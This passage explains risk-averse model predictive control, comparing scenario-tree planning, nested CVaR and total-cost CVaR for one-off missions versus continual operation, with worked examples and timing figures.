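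A scenario tree allows more general reactions because it branches wherever the system could develop in different ways, and the planner chooses a separate action for each node. In *Risk-averse model predictive control* (2017), the controller solves for all of these actions together and executes only the one at the root. CoLaP's branching is a small version of the same idea.

Trees also suit nested risk measures. As *Risk-Averse Model Predictive Operation Control of Islanded Microgrids* (2018) explains, the planner computes the risk at each node from the costs of its children, then works back towards the root. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies nested risk measures on a tree to both the cost and the chance constraints.

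The obstacle is the size of the tree. Singh and colleagues timed their method on a system with five state variables and six possible disturbances per step. Planning two steps ahead required 7 nodes and 0.02 seconds, four steps required 259 nodes and 1.84 seconds, and five steps required 1,555 nodes and 55 seconds. They suggest the method for systems that switch slowly between modes rather than for fast ones. A full tree would be far too large to compute over the race car's 100-step horizon, so a fast planner would have to branch only at a few important moments or use a simple feedback rule.

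### One-off missions and continual operation

For a mission with a clear beginning and end, such as a single delivery flight, the CVaR of the total cost is easier to justify than nested CVaR. The operator decides at launch whether the risk is acceptable, and the CVaR of the total cost measures that risk directly. Nested CVaR would reject the gamble in the coin example because of a judgement that the operator never made, and this would raise the average cost of the worst half of missions from 94 to 100.

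The controller then has to keep to the original standard instead of computing a new CVaR at every step, and it can do this with the threshold v from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. In the example, the best v at the start is 10. If the controller stores this threshold and tracks the cost so far, its task becomes minimising the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds 10. At the bad node, that amount is 84 for the gamble and 90 for the sure cost, so the controller gambles as planned. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) describes the same method for pension investments, where a fixed wealth target makes the original strategy time consistent. It also notes that forcing consistency on a combination of mean and CVaR can produce undesirable strategies.

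The main argument against this commitment is that the heads branch no longer matters once the coin has landed tails. An operator who can still intervene at the bad node may reasonably object to a 20% chance of a cost of 150. The threshold can also become outdated if the robot learns during the mission that its model was wrong.

A warehouse robot or a power grid that runs indefinitely has no special starting point from which to judge the total cost. If its controller computes a fresh CVaR over each new horizon, it can keep making plans that it later abandons. Nested risk is better here because it applies the same standard at every step and supports proofs of stability. But an α chosen for a whole mission doesn't carry over to nested risk. In the example with ten independent Gaussian costs, matching an ordinary CVaR at α = 0.05 requires a nested α of about 0.6.

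Expected cost is time consistent without any of this machinery, and for continual operation its supporters can also argue that outcomes average out over the long run. That argument is weaker for failures that end the operation, unless their cost includes the value of everything the system would otherwise have done. Entropic risk with a fixed θ is a cautious alternative that is also time consistent, but the designer must be able to choose θ. The per-step score suits a narrower case, in which the robot is unsure of its current state and the harm from one step is largely unrelated to the harm from the next.
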